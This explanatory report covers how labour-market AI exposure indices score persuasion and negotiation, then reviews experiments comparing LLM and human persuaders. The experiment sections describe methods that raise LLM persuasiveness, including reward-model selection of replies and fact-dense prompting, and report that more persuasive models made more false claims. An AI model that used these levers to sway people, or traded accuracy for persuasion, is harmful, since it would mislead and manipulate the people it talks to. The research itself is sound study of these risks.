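The economist Michael Webb compared the wording of patents with that of O*NET's tasks to produce separate scores for software, robots and AI. A task involving persuasion gets a high AI score if AI patents describe something in similar words. The method requires no theory about which human skills are hard, but it misses abilities that nobody set out to patent, and an LLM can acquire abilities that its developers never described.

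Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock wrote a rubric to rate how suitable work activities are for machine learning. It scores social activities with the same questions as all others. The scores vary little between occupations. In a comparison by Eloundou and colleagues, 750 occupations all fell between 2.60 and 3.55 on a five-point scale. The rubric's main legacy is its method, which Eloundou and colleagues adapted for LLMs.

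Other researchers continued to treat social interaction as protection against automation. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) started from Felten's exposure scores and added a measure of complementarity, meaning how likely AI is to assist workers rather than replace them. Face-to-face discussion, public speaking and responsibility for other people raise a job's complementarity. A judge and a telemarketer can therefore have similar exposure but very different risks of replacement. This adjustment could be right even if LLMs are excellent persuaders, because people may still refuse to let a machine judge them.

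Steele (2024), in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect Employment?*, made a stronger claim about what machines find difficult. Steele thought it implausible that Felten's index gave high exposure to teachers and mental health counsellors, whose work is so interpersonal. Steele's draft instead rates O*NET's 41 work activities on three bottlenecks. One is theory of mind, which means working out what other people think and feel, and selling is among the examples. The others are flexible dexterity and setting goals or strategy. Each bottleneck makes an activity one-third safe, and the score for a job is

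risk = Σ (1 − safety) × relative importance × (1 − level / 100),

where the sum covers all 41 activities and level is O*NET's rating on the 0-to-100 range.

If selling is rated at level 60 and theory of mind is its only bottleneck, its risk before weighting by importance is (1 − 1/3) × (1 − 0.6), or 0.27. Without the bottleneck it would be 0.40. The level rating lowers the risk more than theory of mind does, and an activity at level 100 has no risk, whatever it involves. Steele calls this an important assumption, and reading Frey and Osborne's ranking as a forecast about levels of persuasion requires it too. A second version of the index gives dexterity twice the weight of theory of mind, because machines with sensors and moving parts are expensive to build. In this version, selling has a slightly lower risk, 0.24, because the version also assumes that automating anything involves some friction.

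### Halving the time a task takes

Eloundou and colleagues scored individual tasks, and their 2023 labels became the standard that later indices compare themselves with. Raters imagined a worker of average expertise with a laptop and an LLM that could handle about 2,000 words of text. They then chose between three main labels:

- **E0, no exposure:** the LLM cannot cut the time for the task by at least half without lowering its quality.
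- **E1, direct exposure:** the LLM can do so on its own, through an interface like ChatGPT.
- **E2, exposure through software:** the LLM cannot do so on its own, but software built on top of it could.

A fourth label, E3, covered tasks that needed image capabilities, and the analysis merged it with E2. Quality counted as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped.

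The researchers and a group of annotators who had reviewed LLM outputs for OpenAI did the human labelling, and GPT-4 labelled the tasks separately. For each occupation, they calculated three scores from the shares of its tasks in each class:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

About 15 percent of all tasks counted as directly exposed. Adding E2 raised the share to 47 percent under the human labels and 56 percent under GPT-4's. So most of the tasks in the widest measure counted as exposed only with software that raters had to imagine.

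People and GPT-4 agreed on whether exposure was direct for about 81 percent of tasks. Two raters who each picked 15 percent of tasks at random would agree almost as often, about 75 percent of the time, mostly on which tasks were not exposed. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings was only 0.22, though it rose to 0.59 for β.

Three decisions determined how the index treated persuasion and negotiation. The first was a rule that raters should label any task requiring "a high degree of human interaction" E0. The rule's only example was in-person demonstrations, and Eloundou and colleagues did not say whether a telephone call or an exchange of messages also counted. A rater who applied the rule broadly would mark much sales work as unexposed without considering what an LLM could do.

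The second was a worked example that labelled "Negotiate purchases or contracts" E2. The explanation was that each side could write down its point of view and an LLM could then resolve the dispute, although many people would first have to agree to use the new tool. This describes mediation and does not consider that a buyer could have an LLM write better offers without the seller's consent or knowledge. Negotiations were also among the tasks that people and GPT-4 tended to have trouble labelling, because an LLM might in theory do the work, but only if several people changed their habits.

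The third was the choice of skills to analyse. To find out which skills go with exposure, the researchers ran a regression on O*NET's importance ratings for ten basic skills, such as Writing and Speaking. They added only Programming from the longer list of cross-functional skills, which includes Persuasion and Negotiation, "because of our prior knowledge about the models' ability to code". Programming and Writing had the strongest positive relationships with direct exposure, with coefficients of 0.64 and 0.37. The regression can't show whether jobs that require more persuasion are more exposed, because it didn't include Persuasion.

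Speaking had no clear relationship with direct exposure (−0.03, standard error 0.04) but a positive one with the widest measure (0.29). Raters apparently thought LLMs could help with spoken work once somebody had built suitable software. Public relations specialists, whose persuasion is largely written, were among the five most exposed occupations on the human labels, with a β of 81 percent.

### A persuasive chat and a showroom sale

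Consider two salespeople trying to overcome the same customer's doubts about the same car. One answers by text chat and the other stands beside the customer in a showroom. This is how a rater could work through the tasks under the 2023 rules:

| Question | Persuading by text chat | Persuading in the showroom |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task need a high degree of human interaction? | Arguable, as the only example given is in person | Yes |
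| Could an LLM alone halve the time? | Yes, if writing replies takes up most of it | The rule has already settled the label |
| Could added software halve the time? | Yes, for instance by looking up stock and suggesting live replies | The rule has already settled the label |
| Label | E1 or E2, or E0 on a broad reading of the interaction rule | E0 |
| Contribution to β | 1, 0.5 or 0 | 0 |

E2 is the most likely label for the chat, because Eloundou and colleagues listed software that suggests live responses to customer service agents as an example of that class. The labels differ because of where the conversation takes place, even though the arguments that might persuade the customer could be word for word the same in both cases.

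Neither label depends on whether the customer buys the car. If an LLM helped the first salesperson close twice as many sales in chats of the same length, the task would fail the halving test and count as unexposed. The task would count as exposed if the LLM halved the time it took without making the replies more convincing. The test works well for drafting or summarising, where the worker wants the same document sooner, but poorly for persuasion, where the main question is how many people change their minds.

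The annotators also often lacked the information they needed to apply the rules, because they mostly did not know which occupations a work activity came from. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" belongs both to casino cashiers, who handle cash in person, and to online merchants, who do everything on a computer. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged this and added that their annotators knew LLMs well but came from too narrow a range of occupations.

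### How the credit for future software changes the count

The example rated negotiating a purchase E2, so its score depends entirely on how much credit that class gets. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, tested how far this choice affects the results. They gave E0 tasks a score of 0, E1 tasks a score of 1, and E2 and E3 tasks a score of δ. An occupation's exposure is then

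ε_k = Σ_i π_ki β_ki,

where β_ki is the score of task *i* and π_ki is the share of working time that occupation *k* spends on it. Eloundou and colleagues had used δ = 0.5. Mouchel and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1 and counted the US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5.

They did this for the 2023 labels from GPT-4 and for a new index of their own. To build the index, they had seven models with publicly downloadable weights rate 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks. They gave the models news and research passages about AI and information about working conditions, including how often the job involves face-to-face discussion. One version of the index averages the seven models' ratings equally, and the other weights them to match recorded use of Claude, Anthropic's LLM.

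| Credit for E2 and E3 (δ) | 2023 labels (millions of workers) | 2026 index, equal weights | 2026 index, matched to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The same 2023 labels can therefore put 5.5 million or 74.1 million workers in exposed occupations, depending on the value of δ. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right value, because it depends on how much unbuilt software ought to count today. The new index is less sensitive to δ because its models put only 12 to 24 percent of tasks in E2 and E3, compared with about 41 percent in 2023.

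For social tasks, the new rubric is in some ways stricter than the old one, even though the imagined tool is much more capable and can now browse the web, fill in forms and manage email. Tasks limited by "real time interpersonal dynamics" are E0, while "outlining negotiation strategies" is E1. A task's label depends on the part that takes most of the worker's time, so a union official's work would count as exposed if they prepared for a week and bargained for a day, but not if those times were reversed.

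The effect is clear in the revised labels for spoken and written advocacy. Two spoken tasks were rated less exposed, moving from E2 to E0: "Negotiate bargaining agreements", a task of compensation and benefits managers, and presenting cases to judges and juries, a task of lawyers. Preparing legal briefs, which lawyers also do, was rated more exposed, moving from E2 to E1.

Mouchel and colleagues explain that tasks such as live negotiation moved to E0 because their evidence included no deployed system that does them. The lack of deployed systems is reasonable evidence about present use but weak evidence about ability. Their searches for academic papers required a term such as "employment" or "jobs", so they probably missed most experiments on whether LLMs can change people's minds. They say that low scores for physical and low-wage jobs reflect a lack of documented use and don't show that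 the work is safe.

Some of the low scores also look wrong when compared with how people use AI. Recommending products to customers based on their needs, a task of wholesale sales representatives, scored only 0.16 in the version matched to Claude use, although people were already using Claude for it. Both can be true because a tool can be useful without halving the time a task takes, but this means that much useful help with selling can fall below the threshold. The seven raters were fairly small models judging what larger ones could do, and no independent group of people checked the final labels.

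### Simulated workers

A rater who assigns a single label does not have to explain how an LLM would save the time. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, tried to make that reasoning explicit by having an LLM play a worker in an interview with a labour economist. The procedure has four stages:

1. The simulated worker invents an employer, a job title and some years of experience, and describes the task in detail.
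2. It breaks the task into steps and estimates how many minutes each takes.
3. It receives a request for help that such a worker might send to a chatbot, along with an LLM's actual answer, and considers which steps a chatbot of that quality would speed up.
4. It estimates the minutes saved on each step.

If step *i* takes t_i minutes and the chatbot saves s_i of them, the proportion of time saved is Σ s_i / Σ t_i. Wan and colleagues ran each simulation three times and took the median. They called a task moderately exposed if the saving was at least 25 percent and highly exposed if it was at least 50 percent.

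One simulated computer programmer estimated that a chatbot would save 25 of the 45 minutes needed to design the core of a program, but only 10 of the 30 minutes spent clarifying requirements with a product manager and 8 of the 25 spent discussing the design with colleagues. In this method, social interaction lowers total exposure in proportion to the time it takes, rather than automatically making a task unexposed.

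The extra detail can greatly change the result. For restaurant hosts taking reservations, a rubric that other researchers had updated for newer LLMs gave a saving of 80 to 100 percent. The simulation gave 0 to 25 percent, partly because a chatbot without a connection to the restaurant's systems could not update the waiting list or call customers back. In the simulation, 46.6 percent of 857 occupations had at least half their tasks moderately or highly exposed, compared with 68.7 percent under the rubric. Physical work was the most common obstacle, and others included live interaction, privacy and access to private systems.

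These obstacles arise partly because Wan and colleagues limited the simulation to chatbots, which leaves out agents that can operate other software. The minutes are also an LLM's guesses, made without experience of the job. The simulated worker sees a real answer from an LLM, but no simulated customer reads it and decides whether to buy, so the results can include a saleswoman's time savings but not her success rate.

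Their analysis of skills followed the 2023 one and again covered only the ten basic skills plus Programming, so it still left out Persuasion and Negotiation three years after the first LLM index excluded them. Speaking (0.66) and Active Listening (0.64) correlated more strongly than Programming (0.56) with the share of tasks at least moderately exposed.

### A test of all 35 skills

In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) did include persuasion and negotiation. They wrote 263 text tasks covering every O*NET skill and gave them to four LLMs, one each from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Mistral. A program scored each response out of 10. Each skill's score is the average across its tasks and the four models, converted to a 100-point scale.

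Mathematics scored highest, at 73.2, followed by Programming at 71.8. Persuasion and Negotiation each scored between 51.5 and 61.7, roughly in the middle of the ranking. The six social skills averaged 57.3, with Social Perceptiveness the lowest at 51.5. Active Listening scored lowest of all 35 skills, at 42.2.

Jadhav and Danve's scores do not support their conclusion that LLMs cannot replicate the subtle human communication that skills such as persuasion and negotiation require. Their scoring program awarded points for completeness, depth, signs of reasoning and the difficulty of the task, which it judged from surface features such as length, structure and certain keywords. It did not check whether an answer was correct or convincing. As a result, the models scored better on hard tasks (61.0) than on easy ones (53.2), which Jadhav and Danve attribute to the longer answers that hard tasks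 produce.

Other results in the ranking point to the same problem. Reading Comprehension came second from last and Writing fourth from last, although these are among the things LLMs do most. Technical skills, which include maintaining equipment and operating machinery, averaged 62.1, higher than the social skills. A model earned those points by writing about machinery rather than operating it.

The four models' overall scores were within 3.6 points of each other, which Jadhav and Danve took as a sign that the skill matters more than the model. But when Wan and colleagues had an LLM judge compare the content of models' responses to work requests, the models differed most on activities that involve instructing or advising people. Scores based on surface features may be too crude to detect differences in how well models communicate.

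The negotiation tasks described a situation with several parties and asked for a strategy. Each model gave one written response per task, and no other party made a counter-offer.

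## Controlled experiments on persuasion

Testing persuasion requires a listener who might change their mind, and none of the indices included one. Researchers have since run many experiments in which members of the public talk with an LLM and report their views before and after. The LLMs usually change people's views, and in the newest experiments they are more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. However, most of this evidence comes from short text conversations with paid participants, and the effects generally shrink within months.

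### How to read a persuasion effect

Participants usually come through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They first rate how far they agree with a statement, for example that the US minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour. A computer then assigns each of them at random to a conversation with a persuader or to a control group, which might chat about something non-political instead. Finally, everyone rates the statement again. The persuasion effect is

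effect = M_persuaded − M_control,

where M is a group's average rating at the end. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average beforehand, so a clear difference afterwards is probably due to the persuader. The control group matters because ratings can drift when people answer the same question twice. To compare an LLM with people, researchers assign another group to human persuaders and subtract one effect from the other.

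Researchers report effects in percentage points, but the meaning of a point depends on what they measure. If participants rate their agreement from 0 to 100, an effect of 10 points means that the average rating ended 10 points higher than in the control group. Everyone could have moved by 10 points, or one person in five by 50, and nobody may have switched from opposition to support. If researchers record whether each person supports a policy, an effect of 10 points means 10 more supporters in every hundred people. If the outcome is a donation out of a £1 bonus, it means an extra 10 pence per person. A 20-point effect in one study is therefore not necessarily bigger than a 10-point effect in another.

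Some studies ask bystanders which argument seems more convincing. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, took posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, and had three small or older LLMs write replies. They compared these with human replies that had changed the poster's mind. In 83 percent of cases, paid online workers judged the LLM's reply more likely to change the poster's mind. The posters never saw the LLMs' replies, so the study measured how persuasive the replies looked, which may be a poor guide to how many people they would persuade.

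### What makes an LLM more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments on measured attitude change. The researchers instructed 19 LLMs to argue for one of 707 political positions in conversations with UK adults, averaging nine minutes. They then used another LLM to check the 466,769 factual claims the models made.

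The study's reported total of 76,977 participants is the sum of three experiments (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812). Many people took part in more than one, and Prolific's account records show 42,357 individuals. This repeat participation does not undo the random assignment. The number of persuasive conversations was higher than the participant total, at more than 91,000, because the first experiment included two rounds of them.

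The average persuasive conversation moved people by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant, to see which of these made the most difference:

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 | 6.1 |
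| Ten times as much training compute (predicted) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Reward model choosing the replies of open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model choosing the replies of companies' own models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Training open models on persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) | 7.3 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

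Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and it is a rough measure of scale. Across all the models, the relationship was

effect = a + 1.59 × log₁₀(compute),

where *a* is a constant, so each tenfold increase in compute added about 1.6 points. The cleanest evidence comes from open models, which the researchers could train themselves. They gave these models identical conversational training, so that the models differed mainly in scale. The slope among them was 1.83 points. The largest had about 5,000 times the compute of the smallest, which implies a gap of 1.83 × log₁₀(5,000), or 6.8 points. Among models that companies had trained for conversation in their own ways, the slope was only 0.32 and could have been zero.

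Post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from text, may explain why the relationship between compute and persuasiveness was so weak among the companies' models. Two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released seven months apart were probably the same size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. That is a bigger gain than the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute.

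Hackenburg and colleagues also post-trained models specifically for persuasion. Training open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment had no clear effect. They got better results with a *reward model*, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the LLM drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method helped the companies' models less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to leave much choice.

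The preprint *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that the reward model raised the persuasiveness of Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's smaller open models, from about 6 points to 9. This fits the study's headline finding that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. The small model became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuader about as good as a leading company's model from the previous year, without that company's safeguards.

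Researchers disagree about which kind of post-training makes models more persuasive. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested a version of the same small Llama model by having 835 people read its texts rather than talk with it. Training it on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, compared with a version given extra training only on conspiracy websites. Further training it to favour the more persuasive of two arguments added almost nothing.

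Changing the prompt took far fewer resources than post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each LLM one of eight instructions, the simplest of which was to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points, or 27 percent. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the simplest instruction: recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing.

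Personal information improved persuasion surprisingly little, given the public concern about targeted political messages. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions added details such as age, education and party. None of these versions increased persuasion by more than one point.

The best predictor of persuasion was *information density*, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. When prompted to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and information density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in effects between experimental conditions. But the researchers randomised the prompts rather than the number of claims, so a prompt that produced more claims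 may also have increased persuasion in other ways.

The prompt also doesn't work for every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used the same wording with four LLMs. The prompt slightly increased the effects of Claude, Gemini and Grok on the share of people supporting a policy, but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

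Making more claims also tended to mean making more false ones. The fact-checking model rated 81 percent of claims across the 2025 experiments as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, it rated 62 percent of claims as accurate with the prompt to use facts and 78 percent with other prompts. The reward model reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and the newer GPT-4o was about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one.

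The false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but did not become more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff worked on the study, suggests that a model that keeps adding facts may run out of reliable ones. If so, the falsehoods are a side effect of making so many claims, and listeners don't penalise the model for them.

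Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive an LLM could be under the most favourable conditions by selecting the 500 conversations whose combination of model, training and prompt should have worked best. The average effect was 15.9 points, and about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30 percent of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate.

### Conspiracy theories and votes

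Policy may be an easy subject for a persuader, because many people hold their views on it loosely. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested a harder one in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence each person had given. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, so someone who started at 80 out of 100 would typically end at about 64. In 2026, Costello and colleagues reported that LLMs could also convince people to believe conspiracy theories.

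Support for presidential candidates moved much less. In late summer 2024, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The largest shift was almost 4 points out of 100, but accounts differ on which voters shifted that much. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* attributes the shift to Harris voters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot, and reports 2.3 points for Trump voters. Bailey and Torres's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025) attributes a 3.9-point shift to likely Trump voters.

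The same research included a ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, which divided voters less along party lines. Support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. How firmly people hold a view may therefore matter as much as who is trying to change it, so it is hard to give a single figure for how persuasive an LLM is. Comparing LLMs with human persuaders on the same issue avoids much of this difficulty.

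### Comparisons with ordinary people and advertisements

Francesco Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human debaters in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). Their 900 participants debated another person or GPT-4, and some opponents had personal information about the participant. The best-known result is that GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time. That figure is a share of pairs of debates, one with GPT-4 and one with a human, excluding pairs in which the two were equally persuasive. Dalmiere and colleagues call it a "success rate", which wrongly suggests that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64.4 percent of the people it debated.

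The 64.4 percent figure is another way of stating an 81.2 percent increase in the odds of greater agreement after the debate. That increase turns even odds into odds of 1.812 to 1, which is a probability of 1.812 / (1 + 1.812), or 0.644. GPT-4 had personal information about the other person and the human opponents in this comparison did not, so the figure combines the advantage of being GPT-4 with the advantage of having that information.

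Salvi's human debaters may also have had little reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* by offering human persuaders a bonus for success. (Researchers often cite the first version under Philipp Schoenegger's name.) Participants took a quiz while a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards particular answers, and Claude succeeded more often. The study measured behaviour rather than stated opinion, but people are rarely attached to their quiz answers.

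A review that pooled these two studies with five others found no overall advantage for either side. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 results from 17,422 participants. They expressed each as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

g = (M_LLM − M_human) / SD,

the difference between the average outcomes divided by the standard deviation. The pooled value was 0.02, or a fiftieth of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance (p = 0.53).

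Hölbling and colleagues concluded that LLMs can be as persuasive as people but that results depend strongly on the setting. About 76 percent of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Neither the model, the format nor the subject clearly explained these differences on its own. Together the three accounted for about 82 percent of the variation between studies, but with only 12 results, several factors combined can fit well by chance.

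The list of studies is more informative than the average. These are the 12 results grouped by what they compared:

| Comparison | Results | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 against messages by people | 7 | 7,703 |
| Chats with Claude against human campaign material | 2 | 8,411 |
| Live chats with an LLM against live chats with a person | 3 | 1,308 |

Only the studies by Salvi's and Liu's teams compared an LLM with a person in live conversation, and they included just 7.5 percent of the participants. Most of the other participants read a single message, usually from a GPT-3-generation model, or talked with one version of Claude. LLMs have the least advantage in single messages, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation. In Dalmiere's experiment, a text by GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than a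 neutral text did. Hölbling and colleagues also stopped searching for studies in May 2025, before most of the stronger results appeared. Their average summarizes the earlier evidence fairly but provides little evidence about newer models in conversation.

Chen and colleagues provide something close to a before-and-after test. An earlier study by members of the same group, the source of the two Claude results in the table, found no significant difference between a chatbot and campaign advertisements. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with four newer LLMs and 12,988 participants. On letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, a conversation with an LLM raised support by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 points for a video of a human advocate.

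The LLMs averaged 13.6 points on opposing a higher minimum wage. A technical fault had stopped the human video from playing, so Chen and colleagues used the result from their earlier study, which was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. Both figures are lower than the LLMs' average, but the advertisements lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, while the LLMs typically wrote more than 600 words over seven exchanges. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can persuade people more than an advertisement can, but it doesn't show that a chatbot argues better than a person would in the same conversation.

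### Debaters and professional fundraisers

An autonomous debating system that *Nature* featured in 2021 could not match professional debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared current LLMs with some of the best human persuaders the researchers could recruit. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without knowing whether they were talking to a human.

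The human persuaders included 87 of the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another 56 were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions that everyone would argue for, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Nineteen canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically already held about 10,000 conversations.

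| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | LLMs' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over coached debaters comes from a separate experiment in which the LLMs did slightly better, so the last row does not add up to the same total as the others. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The most persuasive was a coached debater at 9.9 points, 4 points below the LLMs. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with an LLM, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders.

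The coaching lasted about eight hours. Debaters could practise against the LLM that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and check what the LLM would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance.

Coaching the debaters had not eliminated the LLMs' lead, but holding the LLMs to roughly human length and speed did. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while an unrestricted LLM produced 294 words almost immediately. The restricted LLMs made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the types of persuader, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, which supports the earlier finding about information density. The number of *accurate* claims was a weaker predictor,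 and whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to whether it had.

The equal-speed comparison, in which people and LLMs tied, is the better test of who argues better. The unrestricted result is more relevant to a forecast of what machines can do, because nobody who uses an LLM to persuade people by text has to slow it down. The people who tied with the LLM were also champion debaters who had trained against it, a much higher standard than most sales work requires. However, the interface may have exaggerated the gap in the unrestricted result, because human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers or type while they waited for a reply, as a professional working by text might.

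Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. The conversations were all in text, and people might also be more persuasive face to face, where their voice, presence or standing may count for more. The researchers cite two findings that make a large difference less likely. Political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and attentive listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

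### Donations and petitions

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a task very close to O*NET's low-level example of persuasion, soliciting donations for a charity. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6 and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

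Compared with a control group, canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking with Claude, and those who donated gave more. The researchers had told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve, a strategy that had worked in earlier research. The canvassers had their own experience to draw on, but text chat may not have suited them.

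*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people. LLMs increased the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that the LLMs with larger effects on attitudes also had larger effects on behaviour. We therefore cannot use a study of opinions to predict how many people will act, and a method that works for opinions may be wrong for behaviour, or vice versa.

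### How long the effects last

The evidence on how long persuasion lasts is mixed. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the reduction in conspiracy belief had not faded after two months. In the 2025 experiments on policy, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Science News reports that the shifts in support for presidential candidates were also weaker but still detectable after a month.

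Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for longer, asking 2,782 participants from the policy experiments to rate their attitudes again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the LLMs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

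The LLMs kept their lead, but it shrank to 1.5 points. The decline hardly matters to a fundraiser or a fraudster, who collects the money straight away. A political campaign would need to reach people shortly before they vote or keep talking to them, and it is not known whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

### Attention, trust and opposition

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. Those in the expert comparisons typically spent 14 minutes in a conversation about policy. Few people would give an unsolicited political chatbot that much time, and if they stop reading after the first message, the LLM loses most of its advantage in producing information. Hackenburg and colleagues thought this might be the most important limit on persuasion outside the laboratory.

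*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, gives some support to that view. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply a 10-point effect from a paid conversation by the number of people who use chatbots.

The persuaders and participants were also strangers. People often take advice from a friend, a doctor or a colleague because of years of shared experience, so an LLM that is more persuasive than an unknown canvasser may not be more persuasive than someone they trust. But some people now talk to the same chatbot every day, and an experiment with a single conversation cannot measure how much trust that builds or how easily someone could exploit it.

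Most participants also heard only one side. In an election or a court case, an opponent responds, and if both sides use similar LLMs, their effects may partly cancel out. The advantage would then go to whoever has the better model or reaches more people. An experiment with a single persuader overstates the effect either side could expect in such a contest.

The decisions were also small. Participants moved a slider, answered a quiz question, signed a petition or gave up at most £1. People may think harder and resist more when they stand to lose their savings, though successful frauds show that many do not. None of these experiments closely resembles O*NET's jury example, in which jurors hear both sides in person and must agree on a verdict with serious consequences.

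## Negotiation experiments and tournaments

A negotiator has to persuade someone who is trying to do the same and who can walk away. Negotiation results are easier to score than attitudes because researchers can privately tell each side how much every possible term is worth to it. By this measure, one of the strongest LLMs of 2025 beat trained business school students at haggling over a price, but neither the LLM nor the students clearly did better at negotiating a job offer. Other LLMs bargained badly in several studies, mostly because they gave too much away.

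### Creating and claiming value

Negotiation researchers start from each party's walk-away value, which is what it would get if the talks failed. The best option it would have in that case is called its BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Suppose a house seller will accept no less than $225,000 and a buyer will pay no more than $235,000. Any price between these limits, a range called the zone of possible agreement, leaves both better off than walking away. At $230,000 each gains $5,000, while at $225,000 the buyer gains $10,000 and the seller nothing. If price is the only issue, they can only divide the $10,000 between them, which is called claiming value.

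They can also create value, meaning enlarge the total, if there are at least two issues and they care about them differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a recruiter and a candidate have to agree on a start date and on how many days a week the candidate will work from home:

| Term | Points for the recruiter | Points for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Start in June | 12 | 0 |
| Start in July | 6 | 2 |
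| Start in August | 0 | 4 |
| No days at home | 4 | 0 |
| Two days at home | 2 | 6 |
| Four days at home | 0 | 12 |

The recruiter has another applicant and the candidate has another offer, each worth 5 points. If a deal gives party *i* a value of u_i, and its walk-away value is b_i, then

gain: s_i = u_i − b_i

total: P = s_1 + s_2

share: p_i = s_i / P.

Four of the nine possible deals leave both parties better off than walking away:

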